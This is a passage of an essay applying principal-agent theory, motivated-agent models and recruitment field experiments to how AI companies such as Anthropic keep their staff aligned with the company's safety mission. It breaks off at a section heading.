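# Mission-driven culture in AI companies as a substitute for incentives

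## The problem of keeping staff aligned in an AI company

A mission-driven organisation hires, trains and keeps people partly because they care about its stated purpose. Economists and sociologists have long argued that such people need weaker bonuses and less supervision than others, because their goals already overlap with the organisation's. The argument bears closely on companies that build advanced AI, such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. These companies pay their staff largely in shares but also profess a purpose beyond profit, and some people in and around them think belief in this purpose is what keeps employees doing the right thing. Judging that claim first requires understanding what goes wrong when a company relies on pay.

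### Agency cost

Suppose a researcher has two weeks to test a new model before its release. She can run the standard tests, which take three days and which the model will probably pass, or she can spend the full two weeks trying to make it misbehave in ways nobody has thought of yet. Either way, her manager receives a report. If she found nothing serious, the manager cannot easily tell whether the model is safe or she didn't search thoroughly.

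In economists' terms, the company is the principal, which wants work done, and the researcher is the agent, hired to do it. The principal cannot fully observe the agent's effort or judgement. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, pointed out that if both parties look after their own interests, the agent will not always act in the principal's. They defined the resulting agency cost as the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on "bonding" (guarantees of good conduct), and the residual loss from decisions that still differ from what the principal would have wanted. Paying a second team to rerun the researcher's tests is a monitoring cost. The hours she spends logging every experiment so that others can check it are a bonding cost. A dangerous flaw that she never looked for is part of the residual loss.

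Jensen and Meckling analysed only the relation between a company's owners and its top managers, but they noted that agency costs arise at every level of a firm. The lower levels are harder to analyse, they wrote, because the contracts there vary more and leave more unwritten. No employment contract specifies how hard a tester should look for flaws, for example. The economic case for hiring people who believe in the company's mission is that an employee who wanted to look hard anyway would, in principle, lower monitoring costs, bonding costs and residual loss.

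### Why bonuses fit the work badly

The textbook remedy is incentive pay, or pay that depends on results. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why it can do harm when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. Their opening example is a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the tests covered. The opponents preferred a fixed wage to a bonus based only on the measurable part of the job.

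The model puts the opponents' case precisely. An agent divides effort between two tasks, t₁ and t₂, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The principal gains B(t₁, t₂), observes only a noisy measure of the first task, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of that measure. For the tester, let t₁ be the work that gets the model out on schedule and t₂ the search for hidden flaws. If she does some of both, the best rate is

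α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the principal's gains from a little more of each task. The C terms describe how the agent's cost of extra effort rises as she does more; C₁₂ is positive when effort on one task makes the other more burdensome. r is the agent's aversion to risk, and σ² is the noise in the measure. Because of the denominator, the bonus should be weaker when the measure is noisier or the agent is more risk-averse.

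The numerator includes the effect on the second task. Since no bonus rewards searching, the tester searches only until doing more would become a burden, and each extra unit of schedule work then reduces her searching by C₁₂/C₂₂. Suppose that another unit of schedule work is worth 1 to the company, another unit of searching is worth 3, and each unit of schedule work displaces half a unit of searching. The numerator is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the company is better off paying no bonus for punctuality than paying any.

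Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that a fixed wage can be the best contract, even for an agent who does not mind risk. This holds when the principal gains nothing without the unmeasured task and the agent finds an hour on either task equally tiring. Any bonus on the measured task then drives effort on the other to zero. Under a fixed wage, the agent is indifferent to how she divides her time, so she is willing to follow instructions. The proof assumes, as most earlier models did not, that people take some pleasure in work and will do a certain amount of it without a bonus. In the limiting case, where the agent's own satisfaction from the work exactly matches the principal's benefit, the company needs no incentive pay. A mission-driven company tries to move towards that limit. Later economists built formal models of "motivated agents", employees who gain something from the mission's success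 apart from their pay.

A company can also reduce this conflict without relying on employees' belief in the mission. In the same paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom found that a firm should give measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, and that restrictions can substitute for rewards when a job is hard to assess. An AI company can apply this by setting up a testing team with no release targets, so that no one has to balance testing against meeting a target. This does not ensure that the testers look hard for problems, and if they hold the same shares as everyone else, they still have a financial interest in the launch.

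### What shares reward

Shares are a better incentive than a punctuality bonus because they reward the value of the whole company, which depends partly on good testing. A company loses customers when its model causes a scandal, so a tester who owns shares has some reason to search for flaws. That reason is weak, because a single employee among thousands barely affects the share price, and most of what moves it has nothing to do with her. Shareholders also cannot lose more than their stake. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that even the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Most of a loss that large would fall on people who own no shares in the company, and the share price would not reflect their losses.

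The financial interest of staff who own shares seems most likely to conflict with caution when a company considers delaying a release, since every week of further testing gives rivals time. *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports, citing three sources, that in September 2026 Anthropic was considering launching a new model before its stock market flotation to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called on the whole industry to slow down.

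The next episode had the opposite result. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision; Amodei said that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on the news. Delay therefore does not always cost shareholders money, or at least not immediately. But one price movement is weak evidence, and investors may well forgive a short delay that the chief executive announces and explains. The episode also has little bearing on the harder case for a tester who owns shares, which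 is a delay that lets a competitor overtake.

### Markets, bureaucracies and clans

If pay affects so little of the tester's work, the company can watch her more closely or rely on her sharing its goals. In *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans*, Ouchi (1980) argued that the means of control that suits a kind of work depends on how far people's goals differ ("goal incongruence") and how hard it is to tell what each person has contributed ("performance ambiguity"). The table sets out Ouchi's scheme and applies it to the tester in the last column.

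| Means of control | Works best when | What members must accept | What guides them | For the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Goals differ widely but contributions are plain | Reciprocity | Prices | A bonus for each flaw she finds |
| Bureaucracy | Goals differ somewhat and contributions are somewhat unclear | Reciprocity, legitimate authority | Rules | A required list of tests and a reviewer |
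| Clan | Goals hardly differ but contributions are very unclear | Reciprocity, legitimate authority, common values and beliefs | Traditions | Colleagues who would think less of her for a shallow search |

Ouchi's main example of a clan was the large Japanese firm of the time. It hired inexperienced workers, trained them to take the company's goals as their own, and paid them by length of service and number of dependants. It did not need to measure what each worker produced. Drawing on the economist Herbert Simon, Ouchi also argued that a clan could save on pay. Employees normally want extra pay for the risk that the employer will order them to do something distasteful, but an employee who agreed with all of the employer's objectives would not want this extra pay.

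Close colleagues in a clan judge one another by signals too subtle to turn into measures that an outsider could verify. This works when everyone means well, but the group cannot audit a member who only pretends to share its goals, and Ouchi concluded that any tendency towards opportunism would be destructive. Clans also need stable employment, because newcomers take years to learn the traditions. Where goals differ and nobody can judge performance, Ouchi suspected that control becomes ceremonial, as in some school systems. An AI company would be in that position if its staff ran safety tests without caring about the results.

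Ouchi argued from concepts and illustrations and did not test the scheme. It also describes pure types, while real organisations mix all three. Still, the tester's job is fairly easy to place in it. Her contribution is very hard to assess, and this may be getting harder. According to Nolan, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, so the company could lose sight of parts of its own operations. Under Ouchi's scheme, a clan suits these conditions, but only if the goals of staff and company coincide.

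### Three things to be aligned with

Staff can align only with a particular goal, and an AI company has more than one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives the company's public benefit purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits that company to ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and defines the term as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Both statements are so broad that a sincere person could cite either one to argue for releasing a model now or for holding it back.

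As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, Anthropic must balance this purpose against its stockholders' financial interests and the interests of other people whom its conduct affects. An employee can therefore be aligned with at least three things: the instructions of the company's leaders, the value of the company, and the stated mission. These usually agree. But suppose the tester's manager wants the model out on Friday, a launch would raise the share price, and she thinks the model is unsafe. She would sign off if she put instructions first, and probably also if she put the company's value first, unless she expected a scandal. She would object if she put the mission first. Whether her objection or the manager's order counts as an agency cost depends on whether the standard is the manager's wishes or the mission.

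The choice also affects the case for a fixed wage, which in Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis is strongest when the unmeasured task is indispensable. Thorough testing may be only useful for the company's value, because a poorly tested model can still earn a great deal of money, but it is much closer to indispensable for the mission.

Staff loyalties can affect who controls an AI company. Anthropic gives non-founder employees a class of stock that carries votes on limited matters but no financial return. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which generally elects a majority of the board and whose trustees have no financial interest in the company.

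There is some reason to expect staff and leaders to differ. In Brookings' *Researchers United*, a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for over a decade argues that technical staff often care about different things from their leaders, have less of their ego at stake, and can shape how a company tests its models because they are so hard to replace. The essay relies on the investor's experience and private conversations rather than measurement. It also mentions that some laboratories are tempted to hire only "true believers", who will criticise less. Such people believe in the company or its leaders, and that belief could easily work against the mission. Staff at the same company may also disagree with each other. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) contrasts "IPO hopefuls" with effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its time and money.

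### Three kinds of conduct

Whatever employees are aligned with, their alignment benefits the company only through what they do. They may work harder than their pay and supervision would explain. They may stay when a rival offers more, or when their shares have made them rich enough to stop working. They may also be honest and speak up, which for the tester means reporting a flaw that will delay a launch her colleagues have worked on for months.

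Willing effort reduces the need for bonuses, loyalty reduces what the company must pay to match outside offers, and honesty reduces the need for monitoring. Evidence that a mission-driven culture produces one of these is weak evidence that it produces another. Devotion that makes a tester work late and stay for years might also lead her to play down a result that would embarrass the company. Honesty is also the hardest of the three to observe, because long hours and resignations leave records, while a flaw that someone chose not to mention usually leaves none.

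## How shared values and beliefs can replace bonuses in theory

Few employees care about their work so much that they need no bonus, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's limiting case. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), Besley and Ghatak modelled employees who care a lot, a little or not at all, to show how much each degree of belief saves an employer. They mainly had schools, charities and public bureaucracies in mind, but also mentioned "socially responsible" for-profit companies such as the cosmetics retailer the Body Shop. They defined a mission as whatever makes people value a project's success beyond the money they get from it, which could be what the organisation does, how it works or who runs it.

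### Belief as a substitute for a bonus

A principal hires an agent for one project, which either succeeds or fails. Success is worth π to the principal and θ to the agent, on top of her pay. Failure is worth nothing to either. For the tester of a new AI model, success could mean that the model reaches customers without a serious hidden flaw. The agent's effort e is the probability of success, and it gives her disutility e²/2, so each further bit of effort is harder than the last. The principal sees whether the project succeeded but not how hard she worked. He pays her a fixed wage w, plus a bonus b if the project succeeds.

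Her expected payoff is e(b + θ) + w − e²/2. A little more effort brings her b + θ and costs her e, so she stops where the two are equal:

e = b + θ

A bonus and a belief of the same size have the same effect on her effort, but only the bonus costs the principal anything.

The principal's expected payoff is (π − b)(b + θ) − w. A larger bonus makes success more likely but leaves him less of its value. There are three cases:

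- If θ ≥ π and the agent has no good alternative, b = 0. She already cares at least as much as he does.
- If π > θ and she has no good alternative, b = (π − θ)/2. He pays half the difference between what success is worth to each of them.
- If her outside option u is high, b = √(2(u − w)) − θ. He has to raise the bonus until the job is worth as much to her as leaving.

In all three cases, the fixed wage w stays at the minimum the agent needs to live on. She does not mind risk, so the principal prefers to pay anything above that as a bonus, which also raises effort. Besley and Ghatak assume she has no savings. Otherwise she could buy the whole project from the principal, and the incentive problem would disappear.

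Suppose π = 0.6 and w = 0. An agent with θ = 0 gets a bonus of 0.3 for each success and succeeds 30 per cent of the time, so the principal gains 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. An agent with θ = 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.2, a third less, but succeeds 40 per cent of the time, a third more often, so the principal gains 0.16.

Belief does not remove the agency problem, however. If the principal could observe effort and write it into the contract, the best effort level for the pair would be π + θ, which is 0.6 for the first agent and 0.8 for the second. Each agent exerts only half that effort because the principal still holds back part of the reward.

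### When rivals bid for staff

Now suppose that both agents could get 0.125 elsewhere. The table compares this with the case in which neither has a good alternative.

| Outside option | Agent's θ | Bonus | Effort | Principal's gain | Agent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Low | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.125 |

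With the better outside option, both agents work equally hard, and motivation lowers pay without raising effort. In a lecture on the model, *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents*, Ghatak (2026) said that the bonus in this case "taxes away" what the agent gains from her motivation. She accepts 0.2 less than her colleague because the mission makes up the difference, and she ends up no better off than he does. But her belief adds 0.10 to the principal's gain, compared with 0.07 when outside options were low.

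AI companies compete hard for researchers, so many of their staff probably belong in the bottom half of the table. Believers at such a company might work only as hard as other employees, and someone comparing their effort could wrongly conclude that belief is worth nothing to the company, when the company would be saving on pay. Belief could also determine whether the company can hire at all. With these numbers, the principal loses money on an unmotivated agent once outside offers exceed 0.18, but can afford a motivated one until they exceed 0.32.

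How much a company saves by hiring believers depends on what other employers offer them. In Besley and Ghatak's model, the believer's alternative is a job at a firm with no mission, which can offer her only money. But an AI researcher who wants to make the technology safe can choose among several companies that say they have a similar mission. Suppose a rival offers the same mission, values her success just as highly and is willing to give up its whole profit to hire her. Her outside option is then worth (0.6 + 0.2)²/2 = 0.32, her bonus has to rise to 0.6, and her employer gains nothing. On this reasoning, a company can pay believers less only if they think they would serve the mission less well elsewhere.

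Besley and Ghatak cited some evidence that outside options matter in this way. As managed care spread in the United States and hospitals faced more competition, non-profit hospitals tied their top managers' pay more closely to economic performance. Under the model, the non-profits had to do this because profit-making hospitals could offer managers more. But nobody measured the managers' motivation, and a hospital under financial pressure might reward economic performance for other reasons.

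### Bonuses as a sign of a poor match

Employees can care about different missions, so Besley and Ghatak divided both principals and agents into three types. One type cares only about money, and the other two each care about a different mission. An agent gets the full benefit of success only if her employer shares her mission. If their outside options are equal, a matched agent works at least as hard as a mismatched one and gets a smaller bonus.

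In the low-outside-option example, the employer that pays the bigger bonus gets less effort because it has hired less motivated staff, although either employer would get more effort by raising its bonus. Besley and Ghatak (2014), in *Solving Agency Problems*, accordingly called incentive pay a symptom of too little motivation among staff. If a mission-driven company pays small bonuses and gets hard work, that does not show that other companies would benefit from cutting theirs.

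The 2005 paper used the same reasoning to explain why for-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for managers than non-profit hospitals do. Multitasking is a rival explanation, since non-profits may care more about results that are hard to measure. Later researchers tested the model's predictions in lab experiments, where they could control the match between worker and mission.

Matching also gives organisations a reason to differ. Besley and Ghatak proved that if agents are free to move, the only stable arrangement is one in which they work for principals of their own type. In any other arrangement, some principal and agent would both gain by working together. They applied this to schools and concluded that if schools could choose their own curricula and compete for teachers who liked those curricula, effort would rise in every school without more incentive pay.

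### Work that nobody can measure

The basic model lets the principal see whether the project succeeded. That is generous in the tester's case, since a hidden flaw may come to light years after launch or never. In his lecture, Ghatak considered a principal whose evidence of success is right only with probability q. The agent's effort becomes

e = b(2q − 1) + θ

If the evidence is right three times in four, each unit of bonus has half its earlier effect. If it is right half the time, the bonus has no effect, and she works only as hard as her belief makes her.

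Ghatak also added motivation to Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of two tasks, one measured and one not. Suppose that the tester values both meeting the schedule and searching for flaws at 0.2, and that each unit of work on one task adds half a unit to the burden of doing more of the other. With no bonus, she puts about 0.13 into each. A bonus of 0.1 for schedule work doubles that work to 0.27 and halves her searching to 0.07. A bonus of 0.2 ends the searching. An unmotivated tester would never have searched, so a company gains a great deal from hiring someone who cares, but a bonus for schedule work can wipe out all of that gain.

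### Why a good match resists change

Besley and Ghatak warned that matching on mission can entrench conservatism. A purely profit-driven organisation adopts any change that raises π. In a mission-driven one that still pays a bonus, the principal gains (π + θ)²/4 − w, so he must also consider the change's effect on θ. Suppose a reform would raise π from 0.6 to 0.7 but lower θ from 0.2 to 0.05 because the staff dislike it. Ignoring w, his gain would fall from 0.16 to about 0.14, so he would reject the reform. If the staff cared only about money, the same reform would raise his gain from 0.09 to about 0.12, so he would adopt it.

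Whether this is a fault depends on the reform. If π is mostly revenue, staff who dislike the reform may stop an AI company from launching a product that conflicts with its mission. But they could also block a needed change, such as abandoning a safety method that they joined the company to work on.

Change from outside runs into the same difficulty. Donors who give money on condition that an organisation changes its mission may make it less productive, because its staff care less about the new mission. Besley and Ghatak made the same point about public bureaucracies. When an election brings in a new principal, effort falls until people who like the new mission replace those who liked the old one. A mission-driven workforce therefore saves money while the mission stays the same, but makes the mission harder to change.

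### Wanting the same thing and disagreeing about how to get it

In Besley and Ghatak's model, principal and agent may value success differently but, unlike real colleagues, they never disagree about how to achieve it. Two people who both want AI to benefit humanity share values, but they share beliefs only if they also agree on matters of fact, such as whether a particular model is safe to release or whether a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead.

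Without shared beliefs, strong motivation can make an employee harder to direct. *Too Motivated?* (Van den Steen, 2005) models people who openly disagree about the best course of action. An employee who badly wants a good outcome is more likely to follow her own view of how to get it, and so to disobey.

Suppose a manager orders a release on Friday. The tester thinks that a Friday release has a 50 per cent chance of going well and that another month of testing would raise this to 80 per cent. She would lose 0.1 in standing by refusing the order. Success is worth b + θ to her, where b is her bonus and θ is her belief, so she refuses if 0.3 × (b + θ) is more than 0.1, which means that b + θ must exceed a third. If success is worth less to her than that, she approves the release.

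A bonus gives an employee another reason to act on her own belief. Van den Steen concluded that pay for performance, which is supposed to solve agency problems, can create them when people disagree. He also found that a company may do better to hire people with low intrinsic motivation, and that one with highly motivated staff has to coordinate them by means other than orders.

The tester's refusal, however, hurts the mission only if the manager was right about the risk. If an AI company hires people who believe in its mission but disagree with its leaders, they may refuse good orders as well as bad ones. An outsider can't tell whether an order was good or bad from how sincere or devoted the employee who refused it is.

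### What shared beliefs save and what they cost

A company can avoid such conflicts by hiring people who share its leaders' beliefs as well as their values. In *Culture Clash*, Van den Steen (2010) concluded that shared beliefs lead to more delegation, less monitoring, greater satisfaction and more effort in carrying out decisions. Colleagues coordinate faster, communicate more and spend less time trying to influence one another, but they experiment less and collect less information.

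A manager has less need to check an employee's work when the two share beliefs. Suppose the employee must choose between two ways of training a model, and the manager is 90 per cent sure that the first is the safe one. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. She can review his choice and overrule it, but the review subtracts 0.2 from the payoff. If he prefers the second method, she expects him to be right one time in ten. Overruling him would raise that to nine in ten, a gain of 0.8, so she checks. If he prefers the first method, a review would only confirm his choice, so she doesn't check.

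The manager saves 0.2 by having an employee who agrees with her, so she would pay up to 0.2 extra to hire one. An outsider who thinks the two methods are equally likely to be safe would give each employee an even chance of being right, and the manager no better chance. The outsider would therefore consider it a waste to check either employee or to pay extra for the one who agrees with the manager.

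In *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)*, Van den Steen (2005) concludes that, from an outsider's viewpoint, firms on average invest too much in homogeneity. People want colleagues who will "do the right thing", but they judge what is right by their own beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, a like-minded colleague will make the same mistake. A particular company's leaders may still know far more than their critics, and choosing people who agree with them may be worthwhile. But they cannot use that agreement as evidence that they are right, because they chose people for agreeing.

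Van den Steen argues that such a culture can arise without anyone planning it, when people choose like-minded colleagues and then learn from the same experience. He expected beliefs to be most uniform in successful, older firms where employees make important decisions and, within a firm, among the most important employees. He also predicted that managers would be especially selective about early hires, because a firm's early beliefs tend to persist.

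Strong cultures are hard to evaluate because they are linked with success. In the published version, *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (2010), Van den Steen suggested that culture may appear to improve performance because success produces the culture. If so, an unusually united staff at a leading AI company is poor evidence that unity put the company in the lead.

### Why a tester should doubt her manager

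The loss of information matters most when the job is to gather it. Suppose a test could show for certain which of the two training methods is safe, again at a cost of 0.2. The manager is already 90 per cent sure, so the test is worth only 0.1 to her, and the same to a tester who shares her belief. A tester who is 90 per cent sure of the other method expects the test to prove him right and change the manager's mind, so it is worth 0.9 to him and he will run it even if he has to bear the cost himself. The economist Roland Bénabou modelled a further danger, in which members of a group ignore bad news because the others do.

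Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, studied an adviser and a decision maker who want the same outcome but hold different opinions. A greater difference of opinion gives the adviser more reason to acquire information, but it also makes him more selective about what he discloses. For example, a tester may say nothing when a test contradicts what he expected. Che and Kartik found that it is still best to choose an adviser with some difference of opinion, and that the decision maker should keep the final say, because an adviser who can impose his own view may put less effort into finding evidence for it.

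This suggests that an AI company should look for different beliefs in different jobs. People carrying out an agreed plan need less supervision if they share the leaders' beliefs. A safety tester should share the company's values but worry more than its leaders about the model she is testing, and she should have to persuade someone with evidence. The company would also need records of every test she ran, including those that found nothing, to make it harder for her to report only the results that support her case. Some monitoring is therefore still necessary even when everyone wants the same outcome. The arrangement protects the public only if the person with the final say can be persuaded.

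### Assumptions that an AI company may break

Besley and Ghatak assume that the principal can observe each agent's type perfectly. If a company mistakes an agent with θ = 0 for a believer with θ = 0.2 and offers her a bonus of 0.2, she succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, and the company gains 0.08 instead of the 0.16 it expected. It would have gained 0.09 if it had known her type and set her bonus accordingly.

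The company also cannot identify believers by offering employees a choice of bonuses. With the same fixed wage, everyone prefers the larger bonus, so a believer has reason to hide how much she cares. Besley and Ghatak (2016), in *Markets Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation*, cited a formal result that no set of contracts can sort employees by motivation when motivation and effort are both hidden and people produce in teams. AI research fits these conditions closely. Ghatak still listed hidden motivation among the open questions in 2026, and noted that screening becomes harder when employers cannot observe ability either. Besley and Ghatak (2018), in *Prosocial motivation and incentives*, stressed that differences in motivation make it especially important to select the right people, which increases the loss to a company that cannot identify them.

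The 2005 model also takes motivation as fixed, whatever the company pays and however long people stay. Ghatak's lecture describes newer work with Besley and Xu that drops this assumption. Some employees leave in each period, and their replacements start out selfish. Existing employees can turn some of them into believers in the mission, and the more believers there are, the more profitable it is for the firm to keep its mission. Eventually either everyone is motivated or no one is, and the outcome can depend on how many believers the firm starts with. A firm that starts with enough keeps its mission for good, but otherwise it may never build up a motivated workforce, even if having one would have been more profitable in the long run, and an impatient firm may give up before the benefits arrive.

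In the basic model, each principal has a fixed mission, so the agent has no reason to doubt her employer's sincerity about it. Besley and Ghatak relaxed this assumption by letting the principal choose from a range of missions. In their example, a principal who can commit to a mission by contract does best by choosing the midpoint between his ideal and the agent's, because the compromise raises her motivation enough to outweigh what he gives up.

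Suppose the mission can range from 0, launching a model at once, to 1, launching only after exhaustive testing. The leaders' ideal is 0 and the tester's is 0.8. Success is worth 0.5 to the leaders and 0.4 to the tester if the mission matches their own ideal, and each value falls by half the square of the distance between the mission and that ideal. If the leaders insist on 0, their best contract gains them about 0.08. If they promise a mission of 0.4, they can cut the bonus from 0.21 to 0.05, the tester works harder, and they gain about 0.14. But once she has done the work, they could break the promise, launch at once, and gain about 0.17 instead. A tester who foresees this won't believe the promise, so she won't put in the extra effort.

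Besley and Ghatak saw this danger of mission drift as a reason for having a board of trustees to safeguard the mission and a leader who is personally dedicated to it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an attempt at such a board. Trustees face what Ghatak calls the mission-integrity problem. The social benefit of an action only sometimes justifies its cost, and only the manager knows when it does. A manager who cares only about profit always takes the commercial action and says that circumstances required it, while one who cares only about the social benefit always takes the socially beneficial action and gives the same excuse.

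Employees and trustees cannot tell from a model launch alone whether the leaders examined the risk and found it small or simply wanted the revenue. A rule against ever putting profit first would remove this doubt, but it would also forbid some worthwhile launches. Ghatak prefers to select managers who care about the mission and will weigh it honestly against profit, which works only if whoever appoints them can recognise such people.

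## Hiring people who believe in the mission

Any applicant can say she cares about the mission, so an employer who wants to hire believers has to ask for something that only believers will do. In economic models, that is usually accepting lower pay.

### Low pay as a test

*Signaling and screening of workers' motivation* (Delfgaauw and Dur, 2007) models a firm that has one vacancy and cannot see how motivated its applicants are. The more someone wants to work there, the lower the wage she will accept. A higher wage makes the firm more likely to fill the vacancy, but it also attracts people who are less motivated. Because the firm has to pick among its applicants at random, it does best to offer a lower wage than it would if it could recognise the keenest one.

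To attract any applicants, however, the firm has to commit to a minimum wage before people apply, instead of waiting to see how little each one will accept. Delfgaauw and Dur (2005), in an earlier version of the paper, assumed that applying takes time and effort. If the firm names no wage in advance, it will offer a successful applicant the least she would accept, so nothing compensates her for applying. The least motivated people foresee this and stay away. The firm then expects the remaining applicants to accept even less, so the next group stays away too, until nobody applies.

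Applicants who could prove their motivation would do so to improve their chances of getting the job. If they can only talk about it, they all claim to be as motivated as possible, and the firm learns nothing.

### What low pay costs in ability

Low pay also puts off able people, who have better offers elsewhere. Suppose a believer values working for the mission at $100,000 a year, and other employers would pay an ordinary engineer $300,000 and an outstanding one $500,000.

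| Salary offered | Who would accept | Who is left if the company hires only outstanding engineers |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | Ordinary believers | Nobody |
| $350,000 | All ordinary engineers | Nobody |
| $450,000 | All ordinary engineers and outstanding believers | Outstanding believers |
| $550,000 | Everyone | All outstanding engineers, whether they believe or not |

If the company offers $250,000, it gets people who believe in the mission but are less able. If it offers $450,000, it can get people with both belief and ability by testing for ability, which is much easier to test than belief. An outstanding engineer who accepts $450,000 is giving up $50,000 she could earn elsewhere, so she must care about the mission. If the offer is $550,000, the company can't tell from her acceptance whether she does.

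Barigozzi and Burani, in *Bidimensional Screening with Intrinsically Motivated Workers*, showed that a firm can sort workers by ability and motivation, even when it can observe neither, by offering a choice of workloads, each with its own pay. They suggested that hospitals do this with nurses' hours, with able, motivated nurses choosing the most overtime and less able and unmotivated ones choosing part-time work. But this method requires the employer to verify effort, which an AI company cannot easily do with a safety tester.

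The same economists also questioned whether an employer with a mission must end up with less able workers. In Barigozzi and Burani's *Competition and Screening with Motivated Workers*, a firm with a mission competes for staff with an ordinary firm. If neither firm is efficient enough to hire everyone, workers divide by motivation, and the two firms end up with equally able staff. The mission-driven firm often pays its workers less than the ordinary firm would, and the gap is widest for the most able. This result also depends on the employer observing effort and on the rival having no mission.

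### Who else wants the job

Low pay keeps out people who don't care about the work, but it may not keep out people who care about it and want the opposite of what their employer wants. Prendergast (2007) found that self-selection can fill a bureaucracy with both the people its principal most wants and the people its principal least wants.

Prendergast's 2004 version of *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* explains why a job can attract both people devoted to its goal and people hostile to it. Applicants care about the outcome whether or not they get the job, so they compare what they would do in it with what someone else would do. Devoted applicants expect to do more for the goal than the typical recruit, while hostile applicants want the job so that they can do less. The hostile applicants will accept somewhat lower pay to get it. People with milder views have less reason to apply.

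An engineer might think, for example, that safety testing needlessly delays a technology that could save lives. He would have a reason to become a tester, because otherwise the company might appoint someone more thorough. He might also interview well, because he has thought about AI risk for years.

Raising pay would not solve this problem. In Prendergast's model, a higher wage attracts people who are motivated by money, and once it is high enough, everyone applies and the staff become a random sample of the workforce. The result requires that people hold strong, widely differing views and that the job gives them real discretion. Safety testing at an AI company seems to meet both conditions, although Prendergast did not test the model on data.

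### Field experiments on pay and recruitment

Economists have tested whether better rewards drive away prosocial applicants (those who want to help others). In 2011, the Mexican government was hiring 350 community development agents to work in poor and often violent areas. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi randomly varied the advertised wage (*Strengthening State Capabilities*, 2013). According to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, 65 recruitment sites advertised 5,000 pesos a month, about $500, and 41 advertised 3,750 pesos.

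The higher wage attracted people who had earned 22 per cent more in their previous jobs and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on a measure of public service motivation, so there was no sign that better pay had deterred public-spirited applicants. But the motivation score came from an exam that applicants sat to get the job, and those who stood to earn more had more reason to give the answers they thought the government wanted. The higher wage also raised the share of candidates who accepted a job offer from 43 to 58 per cent. The experiment did not measure how well anyone did the job.

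Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, found the opposite in Uganda. BRAC, a large non-governmental organisation, was recruiting village women as health promoters to visit households, check on pregnant women and new mothers, and sell goods such as soap. They received no salary but kept a margin on their sales, so their earnings varied enormously. J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* describes the leaflets that BRAC used. The job was the same everywhere, but women in some villages read that health promoters earned up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), while women in others read that they earned at least 7,000 (about $2) or saw a figure in between.

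The highest figure raised the average number of applicants per vacancy from two to three. But Deserranno's thesis, *Essays in Development Economics* (2015), reports that the highest figure also made women who had previously volunteered in health care 36 per cent less likely to apply. When asked to give privately to a health charity, recruits who had seen the highest figure gave 55 per cent less than those who had seen the lowest. They were also 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years and carried out fewer checks on mothers before and after birth.

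Some of them may have quit because they earned less than they had hoped. But when Deserranno controlled for differences in prosocial motivation, the gap in quitting shrank by 40 per cent, which suggests the leaflets had also attracted a different kind of person. BRAC now plays down earnings when it recruits.

The Zambian government was creating a civil service post to replace volunteer health workers. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, varied the recruitment posters across 48 districts. Posters in half the districts read "gain skills and boost your career", and those in the other half read "Want to serve your community?" All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned that they had the same career prospects, so any later difference in their work should have come from who had applied, not from what they stood to gain.

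To check this, the economists gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among cards that each named a benefit of the job. On arrival, recruits who had seen the career poster put 38 per cent more weight on career opportunities. After the training, the difference had disappeared.

The career poster attracted applicants who were more able but, on average, less prosocial. But the selection panels mostly hired from the most able applicants, who were equally prosocial in both groups. The explanation is the same as for the $450,000 row of the table. Someone with good alternatives who still applies to be a rural health worker probably wants to help people. The recruits from the career districts made 29 per cent more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. The share of underweight young children was a quarter lower in the areas they served.

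### Why the results differ

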